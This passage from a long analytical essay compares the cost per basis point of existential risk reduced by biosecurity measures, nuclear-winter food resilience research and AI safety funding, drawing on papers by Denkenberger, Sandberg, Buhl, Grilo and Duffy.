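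Even a small chance of such a future greatly lowers the cost per life-year. If we keep Thorstad's 20% risk per century but add a 1% chance that the risk vanishes after this century and humanity lasts another million years, the expected future grows from 5 centuries to about 105, and the cost per life-year falls from $250 to about $12. With a 0.1% chance, the cost is $83, still below the $100 benchmark. Thorstad's correction is right if the risk is constant, but his conclusion requires near-certainty that the risk will stay high. Grilo went further and argued that a 1-in-a-trillion chance would be enough if the future could hold 10^28 lives, though he later came to distrust this kind of multiplication.

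Thorstad accepted that his points about later and background risk are weaker if the danger is temporary, but he expected his separate point about population to hold. He cites a projection that only 20 billion to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. Counting 30 billion future people as well as today's 8 billion makes the loss of life from extinction almost five times as large as counting the living alone. At the survey's 0.008 bp per billion dollars, saving a life would then cost about $33,000, more than six times as much as with bed nets.

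### A plan for under a billion dollars

Snyder-Beattie now runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, where he recommends something very different from upgrading the world's health systems. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the chance of a biological catastrophe threatening human survival within our lifetimes was roughly 1% to 3%. His team's plan has four parts: protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection and medical countermeasures. The first three are meant to keep society running while scientists develop the fourth. *The Four Pillars*, which sets out the plan, estimates that the first three might provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

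Robert Wiblin, who conducted the interview, said Snyder-Beattie's team thinks the plan could reduce the risk by at least half. Halving a risk of 1% to 3% removes 50 to 150 bp, so at a cost of a billion dollars the plan would be at least 6,000 times as cost-effective as the health programme in the 2017 paper. The difference comes mostly from the share of the risk removed per billion dollars, which rises from 0.004% to 50%, because the estimated risk is still close to the survey's 2%.

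This high rate depends on comparing a lifetime's benefit with a short-term budget. Half the money would buy respirators for 30 million American workers, and other countries would need their own. Wiblin calculated that $10 respirators lasting 20 years would cost about $500 million a year for perhaps a billion essential workers worldwide. The table extends that spending over 50 years and adds the running costs of detection and building protection, but still assumes that the plan halves the risk.

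| What the money covers | Total cost | bp per billion |
|---|---|---|
| First three parts, as budgeted | $1 billion | 50 to 150 |
| Worldwide for 50 years, $10 respirators | $30 billion | 1.7 to 5 |
| Worldwide for 50 years, $50 respirators | $130 billion | 0.4 to 1.2 |

The worldwide figures are a fairer estimate because a pathogen that could cause extinction would spread beyond the United States. They still exclude the cost of developing medicines, and neither Snyder-Beattie nor Wiblin supports the "at least half" judgment with a calculation. Snyder-Beattie acknowledged that much of the plan had been worked out only on paper and that his team didn't yet know how well the masks fit after a full day's work. He also acknowledged that an attacker might combine a pathogen with nuclear weapons, or that an AI system might combine one with cyberattacks and drones.

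### Respirators, air and detection

The respirators in the plan are elastomeric, meaning they have a reusable rubber or silicone face piece and replaceable filters. A good one filters out 99% of the particles the wearer would otherwise breathe in. If it also filters exhaled air and everyone wears one, exposure falls by a factor of 10,000, which Snyder-Beattie thinks would stop even measles.

*The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024), from the Center for Health Security, recommended that the American government start with 200,000 reusable respirators for about $10 million, or $50 each. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* gives a typical price of $20 to $40, or about $3 per worker per year. At that rate, covering the country's 50 million or so essential workers would cost $150 million a year. The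 national stockpile held about 540 million disposable masks in 2022, enough to last these workers only about ten days. In the simulations in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025), demand from vital sectors also far exceeded existing stockpiles.

Cleaning indoor air costs much more. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities' *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* puts the cost of upgrading every public building in the United States at $120 billion to $420 billion. The upgrades would combine ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light, including far-ultraviolet lamps, which are probably safe to shine directly on people. The paper estimates that ideal adoption would cut the spread of respiratory disease by 30% to 75%, with a median of 52.5%.

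A 52.5% cut in transmission would end an outbreak in which each patient infects two people, because each would then infect fewer than one, but it would only slow an outbreak in which each infects four. The cut could also be far smaller than the median. A commenter on *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?* guessed that public buildings, narrowly defined, account for less than 10% of American transmission. If so, even perfectly clean air in all of them would stop only diseases that each patient passes to barely more than one person.

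If Ord is right that engineered pandemics carry a 1 in 30 existential risk, eliminating it for $120 billion to $420 billion would remove only 0.8 to 2.8 bp per billion. The building upgrades could still pay for themselves through other benefits. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities estimate that cutting the risk of another pandemic as bad as Covid by 1% is worth $100 billion, so the upgrades would break even if they cut that risk by 1.2% to 4.2%. In *Cost-benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission* (2026), Matysik, Christian and colleagues modelled lamps in Switzerland and Germany and found them highly cost-effective even in a normal winter, although the lamps still need testing in real buildings.

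A philanthropist could therefore leave the installation to governments and businesses and pay for the evidence and advocacy that might persuade them. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities suggest $5 million for cheaper far-ultraviolet light sources, $20 million for a field trial or $200 million for a full programme of studies and advocacy. If the $200 million programme had a 1% chance of bringing about upgrades that removed a tenth of Ord's 333 bp, it would remove 1.7 bp per billion dollars on average, compared with about 0.1 bp from paying for the upgrades directly. The higher figure excludes what governments and businesses would spend on the upgrades, so it is suitable for a donor's decisions but not a government's.

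Cost estimates for lamps are unreliable. *Estimating the costs of pandemic proofing the EU* puts far-ultraviolet lighting for the whole European Union at €15 billion, a number that came from a chatbot. It also budgets €4.2 billion for respirators for two groups, each 15% of the population, but that amount would supply only one of them.

Early detection is cheaper. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, can reveal a new pathogen in sewage before anyone knows to test for it. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States spend up to $100 million a year on such a system, and *The Four Pillars* has a similar budget. Its goal is to detect a pathogen when 0.1% of people have caught it. If infections double every three days, that leaves about a month before nearly everyone is infected. Snyder-Beattie expected one existing project to be able to detect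 a pathogen at 1% by the end of 2025, which leaves 20 days. Gaining the other ten days takes roughly ten times as much sequencing, and the warning only helps if people have respirators.

These effects are stated in particles, infections and days of warning, not as shares of existential risk. A funder can therefore at best calculate how large a share of the risk each measure would have to remove to meet a given threshold. The table uses a threshold of 1 bp per billion dollars and two levels of risk, Ord's 333 bp and the higher laboratory estimate of 0.8 bp.

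| Measure | Cost | Share it must remove if the risk is 333 bp | Share it must remove if the risk is 0.8 bp |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200,000 respirators | $10 million | 0.003% | 1.3% |
| Two years of research on protecting buildings | $20 million | 0.006% | 2.5% |
| 30 million respirators | $500 million | 0.15% | 63% |
| Ten years of detection | $1 billion | 0.3% | Impossible |
| Clean air in American public buildings | $120 billion to $420 billion | 36% to impossible | Impossible |

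Under Ord's estimate of the risk, the respirators and detection would be worth funding even if they prevented only a very small share of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. It is easy to believe that masks for 30 million workers would prevent 1 in 700. Under the laboratory estimate, the measures would have to prevent most of them. A funder who accepts Ord's estimate can reasonably buy the stockpile without knowing the share precisely, but would need much better evidence before paying to improve the air in every public building.

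### Prevention

When Snyder-Beattie gave the interview, most of his programme's budget still went to preventing attacks and accidents. One priority is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check that a customer isn't assembling a dangerous pathogen. To show why screening is needed, he compared the roughly $100,000 a researcher spent building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, with the over $1 billion the United States spent on smallpox vaccine for its population. He didn't say how much screening would cost or how much risk it would remove. If the risk is as high as Ord estimates, a $50 million screening programme would have to prevent about 1 in 7,000 catastrophes to reach 1 bp per billion dollars.

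Snyder-Beattie estimated how much the campaign against mirror bacteria had reduced the risk of human extinction. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them. He initially put the chance that they would cause human extinction at 1% to 2%. Scientists, including most of those who had once hoped to make mirror bacteria, then agreed almost unanimously not to build them, and he thought this had cut the risk by a factor of two to four, perhaps to 0.25%.

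Even the smallest reduction in that range, from 1% to 0.5%, is 50 bp. If the campaign had cost as much as $100 million, it would have achieved 500 bp per billion, far more than any of the equipment. But that rate is a poor guide to what the next billion would achieve, because scientists have already reached the agreement and more money can only help maintain or tighten it.

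## Models of nuclear spending

Money to reduce nuclear risk can pay for prevention or resilience. Prevention makes a nuclear war less likely through arms control, communication between governments in a crisis and safer command systems for the weapons. Resilience helps people survive a war if one happens, mostly by keeping them fed. Governments spend far more on prevention, but the most detailed cost-effectiveness models cover resilience.

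Two of these models come from the same four researchers, including Denkenberger and Sandberg. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021) evaluates preparations for a worldwide loss of electric power. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022) evaluates research on foods that need little or no sunlight. Three of the four researchers have ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that works on both problems and could gain from more funding for them.

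### From a war to a lost future

A full-scale war between the United States and Russia would burn many cities, and the smoke could block sunlight for five to ten years. The world stores about half a year's food. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the people who survived the attacks would starve if the sun were blocked for five years. Resilient foods include seaweed, mushrooms, crops from simple tropical greenhouses, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The programme in the 2022 paper pays for research, development and planning before a war, but not for producing the food afterwards.

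The main calculation multiplies four numbers:

share of the future saved = yearly chance of war × years × potential lost in a war × share of that loss prevented

The paper has two versions of the model. One takes several inputs from a survey ALLFED sent to 32 global catastrophe researchers, eight of whom replied, including two of the paper's authors. The other uses the judgment of a single author, Anders Sandberg. The table multiplies the average inputs for a full-scale war.

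| Step | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Future potential lost in a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 20% |
| Reduction | 151 bp | 53 bp |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |
| bp per billion | 1,900 | 1,300 |

In the survey version, the chance of war comes from a study of false alarms, in which one side wrongly believes it is under attack. That study implied a risk of about 2% a year. Denkenberger and colleagues lowered it because 47 years had passed without such a war since the present warning systems came into use:

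before: 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 30.19) = 2.0% a year

after: 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 30.19 + 47) = 0.8% a year

Each further year of peace lowers the figure, so it averages 0.6% over the life of the programme. It excludes deliberate attacks and any war with China, so the true chance could be higher.

A plan to feed survivors might also make governments less afraid of war. Warnings about nuclear winter helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to cut the Soviet arsenal, and a food plan could make such warnings less persuasive. Denkenberger and colleagues think the effect is small. The warnings raised the expected death toll about tenfold, yet the cuts made during the Cold War reduced the damage the arsenals could do by only about 10%. The survey version therefore reduces the benefit by 4%.

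Both versions also count sudden 10% falls in world food production, which could follow a regional nuclear war or extreme weather on several continents. In the survey version, such a shock has a 3% chance of happening each year and would reduce humanity's future potential by 13%. Preventing 30% of that loss for 20 years adds about 230 bp, more than the benefit in a full-scale war. Sandberg put the loss at 0.03%, which adds less than 1 bp. The survey version's estimate of the loss is more than 400 times as large as Sandberg's, and over half of that version's benefit depends on it.

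### Preparing for a world without electricity

The 2021 paper uses the same method for disasters that shut down industry. A nuclear weapon that explodes high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electrical equipment across part of a continent. Several such explosions, an extreme solar storm or a coordinated cyberattack could cut power worldwide. Protecting the world's grids against pulses and solar storms alone would cost around $100 billion.

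Denkenberger and colleagues propose a backup that costs $30 million to $50 million. About $5 million would buy ten large shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers, with their own power supplies, placed so that 80% of people live within a day's walk of a receiver. The rest would pay for government plans and tested instructions for treating water, making hand tools and hitching cars to animals.

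Estimates of how well preparation would work differ widely. One version of the model uses a poll of the audience after a presentation on the subject at a 2018 effective altruism conference. On average, their answers implied that $30 million of preparation would prevent 40% of the long-term loss from a global industrial collapse. Sandberg estimated 3%.

The table converts the 90% intervals in both papers. One bp per billion equals a gain of 10^−13 of the future's potential per dollar.

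| Spending | Version | bp per billion, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, first $100 million | Survey | 20 to 20,000 |
| Resilient foods, first $40 million to $100 million | Sandberg | 300 to 8,000 |
| Loss of electricity, first $30 million | Conference poll | 4 to 30,000 |
| Loss of electricity, first $50 million | Sandberg | 1 to 80 |
| AI safety after $3 billion | 2021 paper | 0.08 to 50 |
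| AI safety after $3 billion | 2022 paper | 0.2 to 100 |

### Testing the top of the range

Grilo made the same conversion in *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* but gave a range of 30 to 80,000 bp per billion dollars for Sandberg's version of the food model. At the upper figure, spending $100 million would remove 80 percentage points of risk, although Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war this century at 0.1%.

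That range must contain an error. The 2022 preprint describes the top of Sandberg's range as about 30 times the bottom, which fits 300 to 8,000 but not 30 to 80,000. Sandberg also thought a war would destroy only 5% to 10% of the future's potential, so even a perfect food programme couldn't save 80 percentage points of it.

Correcting the error still leaves a large gap. At 20,000 bp per billion, the top of the survey version, $100 million would remove 20 percentage points of risk, 200 times Ord's estimate of the total for the century. The survey version's average inputs also imply far more risk than Ord's estimate. A 0.6% yearly chance of war and a 42% loss if war occurs amount to 25 bp a year, which adds up to Ord's total in about five months.

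The difference comes partly from the chance of war and partly from the damage a war would do. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, while 0.6% a year adds up to 60% over a century, 12 times as much. Ord's two figures imply that a full-scale war has about a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the survey's average loss of 42% is 21 times as large. Together these factors account for a 250-fold difference in the size of the problem, before considering how well resilient foods work.

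The loss also includes damage short of existential catastrophe. Denkenberger and colleagues measure the fall in the expected value of the future, so a war that is certain to make the future 42% worse counts the same as one with a 42% chance of destroying it. Under Zhang's threshold, a 42% loss isn't an existential catastrophe. *Increase in future potential due to mitigating food shocks* (Grilo, 2023) points out that the two measures are directly comparable only if the future keeps either all of its value or none of it.

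The top of the range combines several favourable guesses. A 2% yearly chance of war for 20 years, a 90% loss and preparation that prevents 56% of it would remove 20 percentage points. Each of those values lies within the survey version's 90% interval for that input. The programme might also cost little. At $26 million, the bottom of the paper's range, it would need to remove only about 5 percentage points to reach a rate of 20,000 bp per billion. Rates this high could not hold for a full billion dollars, since 20,000 bp is a probability of 200%.

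### Early money for food, late money for AI

Denkenberger and colleagues included AI safety because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk. If resilient foods beat AI safety, they reasoned, foods could be the top priority. They adapted an AI model from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group that compared causes for donors. Its average inputs give:

- a 5.4% existential risk from AI, from two estimates of about 4% and 8%, with the lower given twice the weight
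- 500 safety researchers by the time dangerous AI arrives, each costing $6 million over a career
- a 3% fall in AI risk if the total amount of safety work doubled
- 2.3 researchers eventually joining the field for every one hired now

The average researcher in a doubled field removes 3% ÷ 500, or 0.006%, of AI risk. With logarithmic returns, the first extra researcher removes 1.4 times as much, and counting the newcomers who follow raises this to 0.019%. If the risk is 5.4%, that is a reduction of 0.1 bp for $6 million, or about 17 bp per billion. This is close to the 21 bp per billion that Hazem's rule gives after $3 billion of spending, although the rule was applied to a risk of 10%.

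The papers evaluate AI safety after $3 billion of spending, which is what the 500 careers would cost, but food research after less than $1 million. This difference greatly affects the comparison because the papers assume logarithmic returns.

| Point in spending on resilient foods | Effect relative to AI safety after $3 billion, survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 times | 100 times |
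| Average of the first $100 million | 20 times | 10 times |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 times | 4 times |

If returns are logarithmic, the 100-millionth dollar spent on AI safety does 30 times as much good as the 3-billionth. If both fields had received $100 million, the next dollar for AI safety would therefore do 5 times as much good as the next dollar for food in the survey version, and 7.5 times as much in Sandberg's. The ranking also reverses in the electricity paper. In its more favourable version, the 30-millionth dollar for its own field does 20 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety after $3 billion. But the 30-millionth dollar for AI safety would do 100 times as much good as the 3-billionth, so AI safety would be ahead by a factor of 5 at equal spending.

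A donor should compare the next dollar in each field at current funding levels, so favouring the more neglected field can be right. But the papers treat AI safety and food differently. The 2022 paper counted about $10 million a year going to AI safety at the time, but placed the field at $3 billion because donors had pledged over $1 billion and more was expected to follow. It made no similar allowance for future spending on food, arguing that governments and companies would probably not do this work without new funding.

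AI safety has since received roughly the $3 billion assumed in the comparison, so the comparison describes donors' choices in 2026 better than it described those in 2022. Funding for food research has also grown. Once it totals $10 million, the next dollar achieves a tenth of what it did at $1 million, and food research's advantage over AI safety in the survey version falls from 400 times to 40 times.

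The papers also report the probability that preparation beats AI safety. For the first $100 million spent on food, taken as a whole, the probability is 92% in the survey version and 97% in Sandberg's. Preparation can be more likely to do better and still achieve less on average. In Sandberg's version of the electricity model, the first $50 million has a 76% chance of beating AI safety but achieves only a fifth as much on average, because AI safety occasionally does far better. The averages are the relevant figures for a donor trying to remove as much expected risk as possible.

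### What outsiders made of the food model

Three researchers reviewed *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for The Unjournal and gave it overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, gave the 40. He found it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could remove about 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. It seemed to him that the price covered inventing the foods but not spreading the knowledge or supplying raw materials, and that the model assumed distribution networks would survive.

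Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the published cost was probably too low and that they had since raised their estimate. If the true cost is ten times higher and the benefit is unchanged, the 1,900 bp per billion for a full-scale war falls to 190. Their reply also wrongly converts a median gain of 2 × 10^−10 per dollar to 500 bp per billion, when the correct figure is 2,000.

Bates also questioned the assumption of logarithmic returns. He argued that if the money buys an invention, it achieves nothing until the whole sum has been spent. The authors answered that cheap early research had already helped them identify the most promising foods. This is a reasonable defence of some early spending, but it doesn't show that returns are logarithmic, and the figures of 400 and 100 times depend on that assumption.

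The paper's conclusion reverses only when three to five inputs are set to their pessimistic values at once, but this did not reassure him either. Those values come from the same small survey and the same author as the rest of the model, so they may not be pessimistic enough. The 400-fold disagreement about smaller food shocks supports his concern.

Marie Buhl made an independent estimate in 15 to 20 hours for Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, written in 2022. She considered a series of pilots costing $10 million to $100 million that would show governments how to scale up food production in a nuclear winter. Her inputs were:

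- a 0.18% existential risk from nuclear war this century
- a 15% to 60% chance that the pilots lead to strong food plans
- a 5% to 30% cut in the existential risk from nuclear winter if they do

Her result was $260 million per basis point, or 3.8 bp per billion, with a 70% interval of about 0.4 to 450. She described it as extremely rough. The results varied so much that she took the median of 11 runs, leaving out negative answers. Multiplying the midpoints of her inputs gives a higher rate, about 21 bp per billion. The gap is probably because she worked with cost per basis point, the measure that inflated Sempere's mean.

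Buhl judged ALLFED's estimates to be about 100 times as optimistic as hers. Most of that gap comes from different estimates of the damage a war would do. In the survey version of ALLFED's estimates, the loss at stake from full-scale war is about 500 basis points over 20 years, 28 times Buhl's 18 basis points for the century. The two differ less on the share of the loss that preparation would prevent, which is 30% in ALLFED's version and about 7% in Buhl's after including her chance of success.

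Grilo estimated in 2023 that preventing every food shock from nuclear and volcanic winters between 2024 and 2100, the most any food programme could achieve, would raise the value of the future by 37 bp. A programme that achieved 30% of this for $100 million would remove about 110 bp of risk per billion dollars. The survey version's figure for full-scale war is 151 bp over 20 years, about four times Grilo's maximum for the whole period to 2100.

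His figure is a weak check, though, because its 90% interval runs from −73 to 199 bp and his model values the future in a strange way. He measures a country's influence on the future by its GDP and assumes that influence from less democratic countries is probably bad. As a result, preventing famine in China lowers the value of the future by 45 bp in his model. Grilo acknowledged that the future would improve in the model if China's GDP fell to zero without affecting democracies, and said this confused him.

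### Extinction or a worse future

Grilo thinks a nuclear war would be very unlikely to kill everyone. He expects 0.001 bp of extinction risk over ten years. Even if nuclear war accounted for all of that risk, a $100 million programme that prevented 30% of it would remove 0.003 bp per billion dollars, a small fraction of Open Philanthropy's floor.

Denkenberger and colleagues can accept that extinction is unlikely, because most of the loss they model doesn't require it. An early version of their model counted only a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers. They later added other ways in which a war could damage the future:

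- Survivors might find it hard to rebuild because their ancestors had used up the easily reached fossil fuels and minerals.
- The trauma could lead to a worldwide totalitarian government or make later catastrophes more likely.
- People could come out of the war with worse values, which advanced AI might then make permanent.

A commenter on Buhl's estimate also suggested that the AI route helps explain why some people expect so much long-term damage from nuclear war.

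These routes are possible, but the 2022 survey asked for one percentage covering all of them, so readers can't tell which ones the respondents had in mind. The 2021 paper acknowledges that the AI route is weaker if industry collapses, because that would delay advanced AI and bad values might fade before anyone could build it. The AI route is a more serious concern if a war leaves industry working and AI arrives soon afterwards.

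Early AI would also reduce how long the food programme is useful. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that advanced AI would either destroy humanity or provide much better protection against famine, so preparation matters only until it arrives. If it arrives in 2038, Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world, food plans made now would be useful for about 12 years instead of Sandberg's 75. Sandberg's estimate for a full-scale war would then fall from 1,300 bp per billion to about 210.

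Food research may be worth funding even if none of these long-term effects happens. An earlier study by Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce found that preparing for 10% food shocks would save lives for $0.20 to $400 each, compared with about $5,000 for bed nets. Bates doubted this reasoning too, arguing that if resilient foods would be cheap enough for poor people when prices soar, companies should see a profit in developing them without charity. The case for saving present lives still doesn't depend on the 42% loss of future potential, which is the least certain number in the model.

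### What prevention would have to achieve

None of these models estimates how many basis points of existential risk spending on prevention would remove. Denkenberger and colleagues agree that preventing a nuclear war would be the best outcome, but they set prevention aside because governments have worked on it for decades and spend billions of dollars a year on it. The American agency responsible for nuclear security was due to receive about $2 billion for non-proliferation in 2021.

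For a rough estimate of what more money would do, suppose the world has spent $100 billion on prevention and each doubling of that spending removes 10% of the remaining risk. The next billion would remove 0.015 bp if the risk from nuclear war is 10 bp, as Ord estimates, or about 0.75 bp if it is 500 bp over 20 years, as in the survey version. A larger expected loss strengthens the case for prevention as well as for food, so a donor who accepts the survey's pessimism about war can't count it in favour of food alone.

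Philanthropists can fund work that governments neglect, such as unofficial talks between rival countries or independent research on command systems. The average return on government programmes is a poor guide to the return on such projects. Some may have become more valuable since the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear work. If returns are inversely proportional to philanthropic spending and nobody replaced the foundation's 45% share, an extra dollar now achieves about 1.8 times as much as it did before.

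The table shows what share of the nuclear risk a $10 million prevention project would have to remove to reach 1 bp per billion dollars, or to match Buhl's figure of 3.8 bp for food pilots.

| Estimate of the loss from full-scale nuclear war | Basis points at stake | Share needed for 1 bp per billion | Share needed to match Buhl's food pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 100 years | 10 | 0.1% | 0.38% |
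| Buhl, this century | 18 | 0.06% | 0.21% |
| Sandberg, 75 years | 260 | 0.004% | 0.015% |
| Survey, 20 years | 500 | 0.002% | 0.008% |

On Ord's figures, a $10 million project to improve crisis communication would have to prevent 1 in 1,000 of the nuclear wars that would otherwise become existential catastrophes. That seems achievable for a hotline that two hostile governments would use, but much less so for another report recommending one. Preventing a war also saves the people whom the explosions and fires would kill, which food research can't do.

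## Models that compare several causes by one method

The food papers compared one team's nuclear model with an AI model adapted from another team's, and the result depended heavily on the amount of past spending assumed in each model. A team that models every cause itself can use the same definition of catastrophe, time span and rule for what counts as a cost throughout.

Using one method also cancels some errors when causes are compared. Suppose a team overestimates the number of future people by a factor of ten. Its values for AI, biosecurity and nuclear work will all be ten times too high, but their ranking won't change. The comparison with malaria nets, which mostly help people alive now, will still be wrong by a factor of ten. If the team overestimates the share of nuclear risk that a dollar removes, nuclear work will look too good compared with every other cause. The method doesn't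 provide that share, so the team has to guess it, and a team working alone has no independent guess to check its own against.

### Twelve hypothetical projects

Laura Duffy built a model of this kind for Rethink Priorities in 2023. She asked whether existential risk work could beat other charity for a donor who cares about the next few generations but not the far future. The model counts everyone who lives during the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until the grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren of today's young adults have died. It assumes that population and quality of life stay near today's levels or rise slightly.

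Duffy imagined twelve projects that each cost $100 million. For each one, she estimated the chance that it affects existential risk, the chance that any effect is good, how much it reduces the risk if it succeeds and how much it increases the risk if it backfires. None of the projects belongs to a particular field, so the model compares existential risk work in general with malaria nets and animal welfare, but doesn't compare AI with biosecurity.

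| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Backfire, relative to a success | bp per billion if it succeeds | Expected bp per billion | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.1 to 1 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.15 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 |
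| 5 | 90% | 55% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1 to 10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1 to 10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 5 to 15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 0.1 to 1 | 50 to 150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 50 to 150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 500 to 1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 0.1 to 1 | 500 to 1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

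Scenario 4 shows how the inputs combine. If the project succeeds, it removes between 0.5 and 5 bp per billion dollars. The midpoint of that range is 2.75, but the published results fit a skewed distribution (a lognormal with the range as its 90% interval), whose mean is only 2.02. On the same assumption, a backfire adds an average of 0.28 times as much risk as a success would have removed. The expected reduction is then:

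0.9 × (0.9 × 2.02 − 0.1 × 0.28 × 2.02) = 1.6 bp per billion

The project costs a tenth of a billion dollars, so it removes 0.16 bp.

Duffy judged how plausible each scenario was by counting the assumptions in it that favour existential risk work. She considered scenarios 1 to 5 plausible, 6 to 9 possible and 10 to 12 implausible. She based her sense of a normal range partly on individual estimates such as Lifland's, and thought that researchers in the field would not give figures of 50 to 150 bp per billion. Sempere's later median for AI safety, 37 bp per billion, falls between her possible scenarios and her implausible ones. The labels therefore reflect how each scenario compares with the guesses in circulation in 2023, many of which came from the same few people.

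### Ten times as good as malaria nets

In Duffy's model, malaria nets buy 19.1 healthy years per $1,000. A project is equally cost-effective if it removes about 0.16 basis points (bp) of existential risk per billion dollars. Because the estimates are so imprecise, Duffy treats two causes as roughly competitive when they are less than ten times apart. She therefore considers existential risk work clearly better than nets only when it removes at least about 1.5 bp per billion dollars, which makes it ten times as cost-effective.

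In nearly all the scenarios, removing one basis point of risk is worth about 118 million healthy years, including some benefit from preventing smaller catastrophes. Dividing that by a 1-in-10,000 chance and 8 billion people gives 147 years per person, close to the whole span the model covers. A catastrophe halfway through would take away only about half as many years, because people would already have lived through the first half. If that were typical, the threshold would be nearer 3 basis points. Duffy acknowledges that the timing of the risk matters and that her model leaves it out.

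The nets cost about $52 per healthy year, close to the $50 that Coefficient Giving aims for in global health. Counting only people alive today, that $50 target converted to a risk reduction of 0.6 basis points per billion dollars, nearly four times Duffy's break-even point. Most of the difference arises because Duffy also counts the next few generations.

The more animals matter, the more existential risk a billion dollars must remove to beat spending on animal welfare. Under Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer or enjoy life compared with humans, campaigns to free hens from cages buy the equivalent of 1,132 healthy years of human life per $1,000. Matching that would take almost 10 bp per billion, more than in any scenario Duffy considered possible. Under much lower estimates for hens, the campaigns buy 73 years per $1,000, which 0.6 bp per billion would match.

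A donor can't learn from these results how much risk a real project removes, because Duffy chose the reductions and the model converts them into healthy years. The model is most useful when combined with a separate estimate of risk reduction. The 21 bp per billion that Hazem's rule gave for AI safety after $3 billion of spending would easily pass the threshold, while the 0.008 bp from the 2017 biosecurity paper would fall well below even the break-even point.

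### Aversion to projects that might backfire

A donor who maximises expected value accepts a large chance of doing harm if the possible benefit is large enough. Many donors are unwilling to take that risk, so Duffy recalculated the results with several kinds of risk aversion, including a dislike of spending money that changes nothing or makes things worse.

Her formulas affect the scenarios very differently, and a simpler rule that weighs harm more heavily than benefit shows why. In scenario 4, the project has an 81% chance of lowering the risk and a 9% chance of raising it by a smaller amount. A donor would have to count harm 32 times as heavily as benefit before the project looked worthless. In scenario 9, the chances are 11% and 9%, and counting harm three times as heavily is enough.

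The table compares this rule with some of Duffy's results, which she published as rounded logarithms. The third column penalises spending that fails to prevent an actual catastrophe or causes one. The fourth is more lenient because it gives credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, even if none would have happened without the spending.

| Option | Value per $1,000, risk-neutral | Mild aversion to making no difference or doing harm | Stronger aversion to raising the probability | Weight on harm that cancels the benefit |
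|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 4 | 188 | About 30 | About 130 | 32 |
| Scenario 5 | 200 | About −40 | About 40 | 4 |
| Scenario 9 | 806 | About −500 | About −400 | 3 |
| Malaria nets | 19 | About 16 | About 16 | – |

Scenarios 4 and 5 have almost the same expected value, but an effect has a 10% chance of being harmful in scenario 4 and a 45% chance in scenario 5. For someone mildly averse to making no difference or doing harm, every project with a 45% chance of backfiring is worse than doing nothing.

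Duffy also tested a donor who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes, such as human extinction. She writes that this attitude favours existential risk work over other causes, but her summary table shows the opposite. At moderate aversion, scenario 4 falls from ten times as good as malaria nets to only slightly better. The text and the table can't both be right, so this part of the analysis is poor support for either conclusion.

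In the model, every existential risk project does more good than harm on average, and no backfire is larger than the success it replaces. These assumptions favor existential risk work. If a project that has an effect is 55% likely to help and 45% likely to harm, a backfire only 22% larger than a success reduces its expected value to zero. Critics of AI safety work fear harms at least that large, such as speeding up the development of dangerous systems. A stockpile of respirators seems much less likely to raise existential risk by as much as it might lower it, so a risk-averse donor could reasonably prefer the respirators to an AI project with a higher expected reduction in risk.

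### The 2023 simulation tool

Duffy's colleagues at Rethink Priorities released a more general cross-cause model in the same series. Users enter a range for each input, and the software draws 150,000 random combinations. Each run simulates whether a project works, fails or backfires, and then whether a catastrophe happens. Any effect on risk lasts a few decades. By default, the model stops counting after 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support, although users can extend it to a future in which people settle other star systems.

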